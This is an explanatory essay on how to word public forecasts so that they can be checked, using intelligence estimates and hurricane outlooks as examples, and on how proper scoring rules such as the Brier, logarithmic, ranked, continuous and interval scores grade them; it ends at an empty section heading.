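# Should public forecasts be specific and scored afterwards?

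## What must a forecast say before anyone can judge it?

A forecast is a statement about something its author cannot yet know, usually a future event. Weather services publish forecasts every day, economists forecast growth and inflation, commentators forecast elections and wars, and AI researchers forecast what machines will be able to do and by what year. Someone later has to decide what the outcome was and how it compares with the forecast. Forecasters call this decision the resolution, and the rules for it, written in advance, the resolution criteria. Most public forecasts come without such rules, so readers decide for themselves whether the forecast came true, usually when they already know the outcome.

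A flat prediction such as "the incumbent will win" can be called right or wrong, but a probability can't. A forecaster who gives the incumbent a 70% chance of winning also gives a 30% chance of defeat, so a defeat does not refute the forecast. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) points out that a single case cannot show whether the forecaster had poor judgment or bad luck. A large number of 70% forecasts can be tested, because about 70% of the events should happen. This match between stated probabilities and frequencies is called calibration. Statisticians also grade each probability by its distance from the outcome and average the grades. Both methods require a stated probability and an outcome that everyone accepts, and forecasts in ordinary language often include neither.

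### What "a serious possibility" meant

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies issued an estimate of the chances that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year. Its key sentence called an attack "a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked one of the estimators, Sherman Kent, what odds the phrase meant. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This jolted the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had all worked over the sentence and agreed to it, what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

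No invasion came, so the board member who had 80% in mind had made a poor forecast and the one who had 20% in mind had made a fairly good one, even though both had endorsed the same wording. The sentence can't be scored because it stood for half a dozen different forecasts.

Kent's remedy was a chart that tied words to numbers. He and a colleague first tried to attach odds to eleven phrases, but gave up because neither the evidence nor the language supported such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers and defined five grades. "Almost certain" meant 93% (±6 points); "probable" meant 75% (±12); "chances about even" meant 50% (±10); "probably not" meant 30% (±10); and "almost certainly not" meant 7% (±5). The chart has no term for a 15% chance, and Kent worried in a footnote that readers would take "improbable" as a dismissal when the writer meant a 30% chance of something serious.

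Many colleagues laughed at the chart or ignored it. Others, whom Kent called the "poets", opposed it on principle. They held that a writer on speculative matters can convey only a general sense, and one of them accused Kent of giving language a bogus precision. Kent conceded that many readers are poets too and will miss an exact meaning however carefully it is written. A companion survey by Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found that intelligence professionals generally agreed on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents but often disagreed on other expressions. So a writer can convey odds with some words, but would have to know which ones.

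Misreading a vague forecast can have serious consequences. Friedman and colleagues recount that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The person who wrote the phrase expected people to take it to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant that the odds were favorable.

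Vague wording also protects forecasters afterwards. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) note that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90% depending on context, and that the common proviso "all else equal" never holds outside a laboratory. They add that forecasters whose predictions haven't come true have two stock defenses: the event almost happened, or it will happen yet. A deadline rules out the second defense. Forecasters can still say the event almost happened, but this doesn't change the result if a deadline and a probability are on record.

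### The clairvoyance test

Most checkable forecasts need six things: a quantity or event, a threshold, a place, a deadline, a probability, and a source that will determine the outcome. An election forecast can omit the threshold, and a forecast of world population can omit the place, but any omission should be deliberate.

Decision analysts check whether a question is clear by asking whether a clairvoyant who knows every future fact and measurement, but has no judgment of her own, could answer it without asking what it meant. Metaculus, a website where the public forecasts thousands of questions, applies this test to every submission. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* list some questions that fail, including "Will the US decline as a world power?" and "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" The second fails because countries now seldom declare war and prefer to speak of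 police actions or special military operations. The guidelines advise breaking such a question into several that pass, such as whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's ranking of economies before 2050, or whether the dollar will stop being the leading reserve currency.

Even a carefully written forecast can be hard to judge if its terms are undefined. In 2016 two members of an online forum bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat or another cultured animal product for under $100. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* reports that, as the deadline approached, it was unclear how to settle the bet because nobody had defined what counted as a restaurant or as selling something regularly. The two sides ended up with an arbiter, who had to define these terms as well as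 decide the outcome.

### "Expect an active storm season"

Suppose a television forecaster says in spring to expect an active storm season. The clairvoyant couldn't judge that forecast without knowing which region it covers, so the forecaster would have to name one, such as the Atlantic basin. In 2026, the US weather agency NOAA gave a 55% chance of a below-normal hurricane season in the Atlantic but a 70% chance of above-normal activity in the central and eastern Pacific, according to Scientific American's *NOAA predicts quieter Atlantic hurricane season for 2026* (2026). Both forecasts reflected the expected return of El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific that tends to hinder hurricanes in the Atlantic and help them in the Pacific.

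A forecast must also state the dates it covers. NOAA's *Early preparation essential to staying safe all season* (2026) gives the Atlantic season as June 1 to November 30. Including those dates in the forecast settles in advance whether a storm that forms in the last week of May counts.

A forecast of an "active" season needs to specify the quantity being measured. It could be the number of named storms (winds of at least 39 miles an hour), the number of hurricanes (at least 74), or accumulated cyclone energy (ACE), which the University of Arizona (2026) defines as the sum of the squares of the storms' wind speeds, taken every six hours. Because the speeds are squared, a storm at 120 knots adds nine times as much to ACE at each reading as one at 40 knots. A season of many brief, weak storms can therefore have a high storm count but low ACE, and two honest people could each cite data and disagree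 about whether it was active. The example here uses the number of hurricanes.

A forecast also needs a numerical threshold. Colorado State University (2026), which publishes its own hurricane forecasts, gives the averages for 1991 to 2020 as 14.4 named storms and 7.2 hurricanes a season. The World Meteorological Organization's *NOAA forecasts below-average hurricane season* (2026) rounds these to 14 and 7. This rounding can affect whether a forecast of "at least average" is correct, because a season with exactly seven hurricanes meets the WMO's average but not Colorado State's. A forecast of "at least eight hurricanes" avoids the problem.

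The probability is the part that television forecasters most often leave out, and it records how strongly the forecaster leans. Without it, nobody can tell a hunch from near certainty, and the forecaster can claim either one later. The source comes last. It should be a body that will still publish the figure when the time comes, and the claim should say on what date to read it, since agencies can revise a storm's recorded strength after the season. The finished forecast might go like this:

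> There is a 65% chance that at least eight hurricanes will form in the Atlantic basin between June 1 and November 30, 2027, according to the US National Hurricane Center's count as of February 1, 2028.

A forecast should also state the date it was made. NOAA (2026) raised its odds of a below-normal Atlantic season from 55% to 75% in an updated outlook, after two named storms had already formed. Forecasting a season is easier once part of it has happened, so anyone comparing two forecasters would want to know which one made their forecast later.

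Viewers on the coast may care less about the number of hurricanes than about whether a bad storm will reach them, since a season with only three hurricanes can still flatten a town. A forecaster can address this by predicting a different quantity. In 2026, for example, Colorado State put the chance of at least one major hurricane tracking through the Caribbean at 26%, compared with a long-run average of 47%, and defined "the Caribbean" by latitude and longitude.

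### Precise and still uncheckable

A forecast can fail even if it is well worded. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for Open Philanthropy (a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving), Muehlhauser (2019) tried to learn how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be. He found that he could learn very little from past forecasting exercises.

Some of the old forecasts were too imprecise to judge. One from 1964 predicted that reliable weather forecasts would come into use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't define how accurate "reliable" was. Another from the same year predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. If the internet counts as such a store, the decade in which the forecast came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users.

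Other forecasts were precise but could not be checked in practice. One from 1967 was that about 232 million Americans would be aged 14 or older in 2000, which anyone who knew the true number could judge. The researchers who tried to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted people from age 15. A 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000, but the available sources had figures for other years.

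A forecaster can fix imprecise wording while writing the forecast, but can only partly control whether anyone will still be measuring the right thing in thirty years. The best available protection is to choose a figure that some agency publishes regularly and to name a fallback, as Metaculus recommends.

A forecaster who gives a date has to say whether the claim will first become true then or could already be true before then. A 1975 forecast described the set of antennas that deep-space stations on Earth would have in 1985. The stations already had them in 1972. A study commissioned by Open Philanthropy treated every forecast as a guess at when something would first happen, so it marked this one as wrong by 13 years. The forecast had no such error if it was meant as a description of 1985.

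If a question can't be defined precisely, the forecaster can write it down loosely, appoint a person or panel to rule on it later, and forecast the ruling. Metaculus once asked whether certain companies would produce fairly convincing evidence of a new kind of low-energy nuclear reaction by the end of 2018. Two named people would decide, and if they disagreed, a majority of three named physicists would. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who ran the best-known forecasting tournaments, describes a similar method in *Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock 2015), where the question is whether a panel of Russia experts will say, at the end of 2016, that the country has become more aggressive than it was in 2015. This makes the question answerable, but the forecast is now partly about the judges' psychology, and panels are expensive and sometimes fail to convene. Open Philanthropy admits that it states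 most of its forecasts about grants imprecisely, because the things that matter most to a grant are close to impossible, or too costly, to define precisely.

Tetlock describes a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Policymakers want to know whether the eurozone is stable or what China intends, but the questions that pass the clairvoyance test concern Spanish bond yields or a naval clash at a particular shoal. Each answer reveals only a little about the large question, so he proposes forecasting such questions in clusters. Ideally, he thinks, rival camps would write ten or twenty questions each, then answer both their own and the other side's. In 2015 he said that nobody had yet done this on a large scale. Even a cluster of answers does not by itself settle the large question. Margaret Levi, a political scientist at the same class, objected that a string of small aggressive acts need not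 add up to an aggressive policy, and Tetlock agreed.

### How far common forecasts can be judged

Forecasters can make some kinds of forecast that the public often sees much easier to judge than others. The table lists these kinds roughly from easiest to hardest to judge.

| Forecast | What can settle it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rain tomorrow | A gauge at a named station | Hardly any, once the hours and the place are fixed |
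| Election winner | The official result | Disputed counts; few elections to learn from |
| Growth and inflation | A statistical office's published figure | Later revisions, so the forecast must say which release counts |
| Seasonal outlook | An agency's count or average for the season | One outcome a year for each region |
| Warning that prompts action | Whether the harm occurred | The action may have prevented it |
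| Scenario | Nothing, unless the author adds a probability | Its purpose is to show what could happen |
| Forecast on a condition that is never met | Nothing | The situation it describes never arose |

Even a perfect record may mean nothing without a baseline, a simple forecast that a forecaster has to beat to show any skill. Muehlhauser's example is the prediction that world population will exceed five billion in ten years' time, which is checkable but worthless. In his first large study of experts, Tetlock asked whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over a set number of years. The answers excluded one another and covered every case, so, as Muehlhauser notes, it was possible to work out how often a "dart-throwing chimp" would be correct and use that as a crude baseline for the experts.

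Warnings are hard to judge because they can prevent what they predict. If forecasters predict that a flood will kill people, and the town evacuates and nobody dies, the forecast was wrong but may have been very useful. Metaculus tries to avoid questions where publishing a forecast could cause harm by changing the outcome. A public agency cannot always avoid such questions, but it can often forecast the hazard separately from the harm. For example, it can forecast the height of a river, which does not depend on whether people evacuate.

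A scenario describes a possible future without saying how likely it is, which is fine as long as nobody mistakes it for a forecast. When Open Philanthropy chose documents for its study of long-range forecasts, it required that one of the authors' major goals be to say which events were more likely, and excluded documents that only described possible futures. Adding a probability to a scenario makes it a forecast, but the probability should be low if the scenario is detailed, since every added detail is one more thing that has to come true.

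A conditional forecast, such as "if parliament passes this budget, inflation will exceed 5%", can be checked like any other if the condition is met. If parliament does not pass the budget, the forecast lapses, and its author deserves neither credit nor blame. Conditions become a problem when a forecaster piles them up to avoid being proved wrong. Kent described his own colleagues doing this under pressure, writing that something would continue "only if" several other things held, without estimating how likely any of them were. If a forecaster also gives a probability for the condition, that number can be scored whether or not the condition is met.

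### Do exact numbers feign knowledge?

People were still making the poets' complaint after Kent's death. Friedman and colleagues quote a question from a standard intelligence textbook about what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance, apart from greater conviction. They also quote the US National Intelligence Council, which explained in 2007 that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". If the complaint is correct, rounding such numbers should not make forecasts less accurate, and it might even help by restraining overconfident forecasters.

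Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 yes-or-no questions about world affairs. They replaced each probability with the midpoint of a broader category, as if the forecaster had used words. With two categories, roughly what a reader gets from "we judge that", the forecasts' average error rose by 31%. With three, to match low, moderate and high confidence, it rose by 12%. With seven equal categories, it rose by only 1.9%.

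Most forecasters lose very little accuracy by using seven well-defined phrases instead of percentages, but the very best lose more. Among superforecasters, chosen here as the most accurate 2% each year, seven equal categories raised the error by 40% on average and by 10% on the median question. These forecasters often say 2% or 98%, and the categories treat a 2% forecast the same as a 7% one. If the event does not happen, moving from 2% to 7% makes the squared error about twelve times as large, though both errors are small. In an email to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, granted that worries about false precision can be real, but said that coarse scales throw away the beliefs of the most accurate and thoughtful forecasters.

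Some of the evidence supports the skeptics. Rounding ordinary forecasters' most extreme probabilities slightly improved the score on the median question, which fits the suspicion that some people say 1% too easily. By a deliberately conservative test, the average superforecaster could reliably use about eleven categories, so there is little reason to make much of the difference between 60% and 63%. The forecasts also looked ahead only 76 days on average, so they cannot show how much precision is justified in a ten-year forecast. But the experiment makes verbal forecasts look better than they are in one respect, because it assumes that the reader knows the exact midpoint of every phrase. Kent's colleagues could not agree on the meaning of a phrase they had written themselves.

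More importantly, the objection confuses how exactly someone states a belief with how much they claim to know. NOAA's updated outlook for 2026 gave a 70% probability to each of these ranges: 7 to 13 named storms, 2 to 6 hurricanes, and accumulated cyclone energy between 30% and 90% of the median. The top of the energy range is three times the bottom, and NOAA says it expects a range like this to miss in about three seasons out of ten. Such a forecast can hardly be called a pretense of knowledge, yet it is exact enough that anyone could see the storm range had missed if a fourteenth named storm formed.

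A forecaster who knows nothing special about the coming season can publish the long-run frequency, which is just as exact, and claim even less. Some subjects have no long-run frequency. Kent reserved the word "possible", with no adjective in front of it, for important matters whose odds nobody could estimate. His readers in government did not always accept this, and would ask what the estimators were paid for. But a reader who knows the convention can see that Kent was not making a forecast that could be scored.

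## How is a forecast turned into a score?

Once a forecaster has stated a probability and everyone agrees on the outcome, anyone can grade the forecast with a formula. The best-known formula comes from Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he wrote that meteorologists had been arguing for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts. Forecasters who knew the grading system could tailor their forecasts to raise their scores, and Brier observed that it is often easier to work out which forecast will score best than to predict the weather. He wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by stating anything other than what they believed.

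His rule is to take the gap between each probability and the outcome, square it, and average the squares:

> Brier score = (1/n) × [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²]

Here n is the number of forecasts, p is the probability given to the event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is the worst. Brier's original version also adds the squared gap for "no rain", which doubles every score and makes the worst score 2.

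Suppose a forecaster gives rain an 80% chance on five days and a 20% chance on five others. It rains on three of the 80% days and on one of the 20% days.

| Forecast | Weather | Squared gap | Days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Rain | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | 3 | 0.12 |
| 80% | Dry | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 | 2 | 1.28 |
| 20% | Rain | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 20% | Dry | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 | 4 | 0.16 |

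The squares add up to 2.20, so the Brier score for the ten days is 0.22. This is slightly better than the 0.25 the forecaster would have scored by saying 50% every day, regardless of the weather.

### Why square the gap?

Squaring makes honesty the best policy, and the proof takes only a few lines. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is q but reports p. With probability q it rains and her penalty is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − q it stays dry and her penalty is p². The penalty she should expect is therefore

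> q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) does not contain p, so her report doesn't affect it. The other term, (p − q)², is zero if she reports what she believes and positive if she reports anything else. Statisticians call a score proper if an honest report gets the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the word "proper" to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy and the idea to at least 1952.

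The algebra also shows that being off by 10 percentage points adds 0.1², or 0.01, to a forecaster's average penalty. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, found the same difference in simulated medical predictions. Adding 10 points to every correct risk raised the median score from 0.054 to 0.064 in one population and from 0.168 to 0.178 in another. The incentive to be exactly right is therefore weak, and shading a probability by two or three points barely raises the expected penalty. A score of 0 is not a sensible target, because even a perfect forecaster expects a penalty of 0.21 when the true chance is 70%.

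It might seem simpler to leave out the squaring and average the plain gaps, which statisticians call the absolute error. But then the expected penalty becomes

> q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + p(1 − 2q)

If a forecaster believes 70% and states a probability of p, her expected absolute error is 0.7 − 0.4p, which falls as p rises. She expects a penalty of 0.42 if she honestly says 70% and only 0.30 if she says 100%. Under the Brier score, the same exaggeration would raise her expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.30. Grading by absolute error therefore rewards forecasters for reporting any leaning as a certainty.

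Even specialists can misjudge whether a score is strictly proper. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about real events. In March 2026 it began to report results as a "Brier Index", which is 100% × (1 − √Brier score), because few readers can tell what a Brier score of 0.086 means. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds first wrote in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that the index was strictly proper. Two readers pointed out that, for a single question, the index is 100% minus the absolute error, which is not a proper score. Kučinskas and colleagues corrected the post and showed that the problem nearly vanishes with as few as ten independent questions, if the Brier scores are averaged before the square root is taken. ForecastBench averages first and uses hundreds of questions.

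An improper score can lead people to choose a bad forecasting method. Gneiting and Raftery took 16,015 observations of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each with five computer forecasts. They turned each set of forecasts into a bell curve centered on its average and used different scores to choose the curve's width. The actual errors were about 1.55 times as large as the spread of the five forecasts, so the curve needed to be wider than the spread. The best width was between 1.6 and 2.4 times the spread under four proper scores, but one-twentieth and one-fiftieth of the spread under two improper scores, which simply reward putting a lot of probability at or near the observed value. A weather service that used those two scores to set the width would have issued near-certain forecasts that were usually wrong.

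Scoring forecasters by the share of forecasts they got "right" has a milder flaw. If a forecaster counts as right whenever the outcome she thought likeliest happens, she has no reason to lie, but she also has no reason to choose her probability carefully, since 51% and 99% earn the same credit. This measure can also rank forecasters differently from the Brier score. In *Evolving with Open Worlds*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested several AI forecasting systems built on the model Claude Opus 4.6. The system with the most correct answers, 73.8%, had a Brier score of 0.351, which was worse than the 0.331 of another system that was correct 73.0% of the time.

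### The price of a confident miss

The Brier score is only one of infinitely many proper scores. Its main rival is the logarithmic score, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

> logarithmic score = −log(probability given to the outcome)

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. The expected penalty is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), and setting its slope to zero gives p = q. But the two scores give very different penalties to a forecaster who was confident and wrong. The table uses natural logarithms.

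| Probability given to what happened | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite |

Under the Brier score, a forecaster who gave an event a 1% chance and one who gave it 0.1% get almost the same score if it happens. The logarithmic score adds 2.3 to the penalty each time the forecast probability is ten times smaller, with no upper limit. A forecaster who calls an event impossible therefore gets an infinite penalty if it happens, which no number of good forecasts can offset.

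The choice of score can change who wins. Suppose that 99 of 100 events happen, and that one forecaster gave each of them 99.9% while another gave each 97%. The bolder forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.0100 against 0.0103, but the worse logarithmic score, 0.070 against 0.065. Both scores are proper and would have favored an honest 99%, which neither forecaster gave. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) cites a general result by Patton about forecasts of a summary such as the mean. Even with unlimited data, the ranking of two imperfect forecasts can depend on which valid score the judge picks. Since real forecasters are all imperfect, a contest should announce its score before anyone enters.

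The choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores depends on what the forecasts are for. For a rare disaster, the difference between 1% and 0.1% is a tenfold difference in risk, but it barely changes the Brier score. The logarithmic score also has a direct meaning as evidence. The gap between two forecasters' totals is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, the number by which a neutral observer should multiply the odds that one forecaster's probabilities were right rather than the other's after seeing the outcomes. In the example, this factor is about 1.6 to 1 in favor of the forecaster who said 97%. However, a typing error or one badly worded question can ruin an otherwise excellent record under the logarithmic score. The Brier score is probably better for a public scoreboard that covers many ordinary questions, because it tolerates such errors, even though it is less sensitive to differences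 between very small probabilities. A body that forecasts pandemics or reactor accidents has more reason to use the logarithmic score.

### Calibration, sorting and uncertainty

A single number does not tell a forecaster what to fix. The meteorologist Allan Murphy divided the Brier score into three parts in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973):

> Brier score = calibration error − Murphy's resolution + uncertainty

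To calculate the calibration error, which Murphy called reliability, forecasts are grouped by the probability stated. The error is the squared gap between that probability and how often the event happened in the group, averaged over all forecasts. Murphy's resolution is the squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, averaged in the same way. It measures how far the forecasts separate cases that turn out differently, and is unrelated to "resolution" in the sense of settling a question. The uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the overall frequency of the event. It is greatest when the event happens half the time, and the forecaster cannot affect it.

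In the ten-day example it rained on 4 days out of 10, so the uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. It rained on 60% of the days with an 80% forecast and on 20% of the days with a 20% forecast. Only the 80% forecasts differed from the observed frequency, by 0.2, and they covered half the days, so the calibration error is 0.2² / 2 = 0.02. Both groups' frequencies are 20 percentage points from the overall 40%, so Murphy's resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. Calibration error minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22, the score from the table.

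*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* makes this easier to see by scoring three sets of forecasts. The forecaster's actual forecasts score 0.22. If she had said 60% wherever she said 80%, she would have scored 0.20. If she had said 40% every day, she would have scored 0.24. Poor calibration therefore added 0.02 to her score (0.22 minus 0.20), and her ability to tell wetter days from drier ones reduced it by 0.04 (0.24 minus 0.20).

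Zhu and Ebert explain that a statistician can correct poor calibration afterwards, but that no such correction can improve resolution in Murphy's sense. Anyone who knew that this forecaster's "80%" meant 60% could convert it without losing any information. (With only five days in each group, the mismatch could easily be luck, and it would take a far larger sample to tell.) If she had said 40% every day, no conversion could show which days were more likely to be wet. Brier had earlier found, in a set of 85 rain forecasts, that the stated probabilities were related to how often it rained but that the forecaster needed to adjust his scale. He added that the most useful forecasts are generally those near 0% and 100%.

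Murphy's resolution is similar to discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not, but a forecaster can have high resolution without discrimination. A forecaster who gave a 20% chance of rain before every wet day and an 80% chance before every dry one would have the highest possible resolution, because the same weather always followed each probability. She would have no discrimination and very poor calibration, but readers could still get excellent forecasts by swapping her two probabilities.

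Murphy's split also addresses a complaint about proper scores in general. Cooke (2022), in *Rewarding Honesty vs Rewarding Accuracy*, imagines an expert who gives heads a 50% chance on each of 100 coin tosses. Her score is the same (0.25 under the Brier score) whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, although in the second case she was plainly wrong about the coin. With 50 heads, the whole 0.25 is uncertainty and her calibration is perfect, while with 100 heads the uncertainty is zero and the whole 0.25 is calibration error. Cooke's complaint still holds when only the total is published.

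For the same reason, a low total does not prove good calibration, and comparing totals from different sets of events reveals little about which forecaster is better. In Hoessly's simulations, predictions that overstated every risk by 10 points scored 0.064 in a population where most outcomes were easy to foresee, while flawless predictions scored 0.168 in a population where outcomes were harder to foresee.

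### Categories, curves and ranges

Many forecasts have more than two possible outcomes. A seasonal outlook, for example, might give probabilities for "below normal", "near normal" and "above normal". Brier's original formula handles three categories by adding up three squared gaps, but it ignores their order. Suppose one forecaster gives the three categories 20%, 50% and 30%, another gives them 50%, 20% and 30%, and the season turns out above normal. Both get 0.78, although the first forecaster put more probability on "near normal", which is closer to the outcome than "below normal".

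The ranked probability score corrects this by scoring running totals of the probabilities. At each boundary between categories, it takes the total probability the forecaster gave to the categories below, subtracts 1 if the outcome fell in one of them or 0 if not, and squares the difference. The score is the sum of these squares. The first forecaster's running totals are 20% and 70%. Since the season was above normal, both are compared with 0, and the score is 0.2² + 0.7² = 0.53. The second forecaster's totals are 50% and 70%, for a score of 0.74. Some services divide the sum by the number of boundaries.

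Experts disagree about whether a near miss deserves credit. Gneiting and Raftery quote the statistician José Bernardo, who argued in 1979 that only the probability given to a small interval around the true value should count, which leads to the logarithmic score. Atmospheric scientists have generally wanted scores that consider how far the forecast was from the outcome. They have the better case when people will act on the forecast, because a town that prepared for a river crest of 5 meters is much better protected against 5.2 meters than one that prepared for 2.

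If the categories become narrower and narrower, the ranked score turns into the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It applies to a forecaster who gives a whole distribution, such as a bell curve for tomorrow's high temperature. Pick any threshold, say 20 degrees. The curve implies a probability that the temperature will be at or below it, which the Brier score can grade. The CRPS adds up these grades over every possible threshold. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) writes it as

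> CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

where F(x) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than x, y is the value that occurred, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if y is no higher than x and 0 otherwise. The result comes out in degrees. For a forecaster who gives a single number and no curve, it equals the plain distance between forecast and outcome.

This makes it possible to compare a forecaster who admits uncertainty with one who does not. One might forecast the day's high as a bell curve centered on 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 2, while a rival forecasts exactly 20. If the high is 20, the rival scores a perfect 0 and the curve scores 0.47. If the high is 22, the rival scores 2 and the curve scores 1.2. Over many days on which the curve describes the odds correctly, its score averages 1.13 degrees and the rival's averages 1.60.

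The logarithmic score can also grade a curve by its height at the value that occurred, but this causes problems for some quantities. Rainfall has a positive probability of being exactly zero, where a smooth curve has no sensible height. Gneiting and Raftery report that in a 2005 machine-learning contest, the values to be predicted came from a limited list, and the logarithmic score encouraged entrants to put artificially tall spikes on those values. The CRPS avoids both problems. It also rises less sharply after a wild miss. If the high in the example is 32 degrees instead of 26, the CRPS rises from 4.9 to 10.9, while the logarithmic score rises from 6.1 to 19.6.

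Few people outside meteorology and finance publish whole distributions. More often they give a range and say how likely it is to contain the answer. Checking how often the ranges succeed is not enough, because a forecaster can make them enormous. The interval score charges for both faults:

> interval score = width of the range + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome missed it

Here α is the probability left outside the range, half of it on each side. NOAA's updated 70% range for the 2026 Atlantic season was 2 to 6 hurricanes. Its width is 4 and α is 0.3, so each hurricane outside the range adds 6.7 points to the score. Five hurricanes would give a score of 4, and nine would give 24. A more cautious forecaster who gave a range of 1 to 11 would score 10 in both cases. Lower scores are better, so narrow ranges help only forecasters whose ranges still contain the outcomes.

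A forecasting method can do well on coverage and average width but still score worse than a method with wider ranges. Gneiting and Raftery showed this in a simulation comparing three ways of drawing 95% ranges over 100,000 forecasts of a quantity that was calm at some times and volatile at others. All three contained the outcome almost exactly 95% of the time. One method had the narrowest ranges on average, 3.79 against 4.00 for the standard method, which follows the true odds at each moment. But it achieved this by shrinking its range to a single point when the quantity was most volatile, and its interval score was worse, at 10.64 against 9.55 for the standard method.

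A forecaster who does well on yes-or-no questions may still do badly on ranges. Chen and colleagues scored numerical questions with a version of the interval score that combines several ranges. One system built on GPT-5.6 Sol got 69.5% of its multiple-choice questions right, one to three percentage points behind its rivals, but scored 4.152 on numerical questions, much worse than the others' scores of about 0.9. ForecastBench could not have detected this in the spring of 2026, because it asked only yes-or-no questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that most clients need a distribution. The Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it would add questions about quantiles, the values that mark the ends of such ranges,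 in the fall.

### One number and no instructions

Economists and businesses mostly publish single numbers, such as growth of 2.1% or sales of 40,000 units. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that scoring these forecasts simply by their distance from the outcome can be badly misleading.

One simulation compared three forecasters over 100,000 days of a volatile asset price. The statistician knows how the prices are generated and forecasts the true average for each day. The optimist always says 5, and the pessimist always says 0.05. Lower scores are better.

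| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Error relative to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |

All of these measures are in common use, and two of the three rank a forecaster who knows nothing above one who knows everything. The pessimist also scores better, by a factor of about 18, on the absolute percentage error, which is the size of the forecast's error divided by the outcome. In three of the four business surveys that Gneiting cites, between 44% and 52% of respondents used that measure.

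The reason is that the price is usually low and occasionally very high, so its mean lies well above its median, the value it exceeds half the time. Reporting the mean gives the smallest squared error on average, while reporting the median gives the smallest absolute error. The statistician reported means, so she did not minimize her absolute error, but nobody had asked her for medians. When Gneiting lets her switch to medians, which are a little under half of her means, her absolute error falls to 0.86 and she easily beats the pessimist. With percentage error, a forecast below the outcome can never be off by more than 100%, but a forecast above a tiny outcome can be off by many thousands of percent. Her best strategy for that measure on this data is therefore to forecast as close to zero as she can.

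The same problem arises outside finance. Suppose there is a 90% chance that hurricanes will cause $1 billion of damage in some region next year and a 10% chance that they will cause $100 billion. The median is $1 billion and the mean is $10.9 billion. An insurer setting premiums needs the mean, while a reporter who asks what will probably happen wants the median. A forecaster asked only for her "best estimate" could honestly give either, and she would look foolish if the score were designed for the other.

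Gneiting therefore argues that whoever requests a single-number forecast must either announce the score in advance or say which summary is wanted and then use a score that fits it. Otherwise, he says, the comparison is not meaningful. This disqualifies many published rankings. The requirement matters less when the odds are roughly symmetrical, as they often are for next quarter's growth, because the mean and median nearly coincide. It matters most for lopsided quantities such as damages, casualties and the year in which some technology will arrive. Dates that have not yet come also raise further difficulties.

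The argument also explains why absolute error is a bad score for rain forecasts. If a forecaster believes that rain is 70% likely, and rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, the median of her distribution is 1. A score that rewards reporting the median will therefore lead her to report 100% instead of 70%. For some summaries of a distribution, no scoring function makes an honest report the best one. Gneiting notes that this is true of a figure banks often report, the average loss they would suffer in, say, the worst 5% of cases.

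### Skill compared with what?

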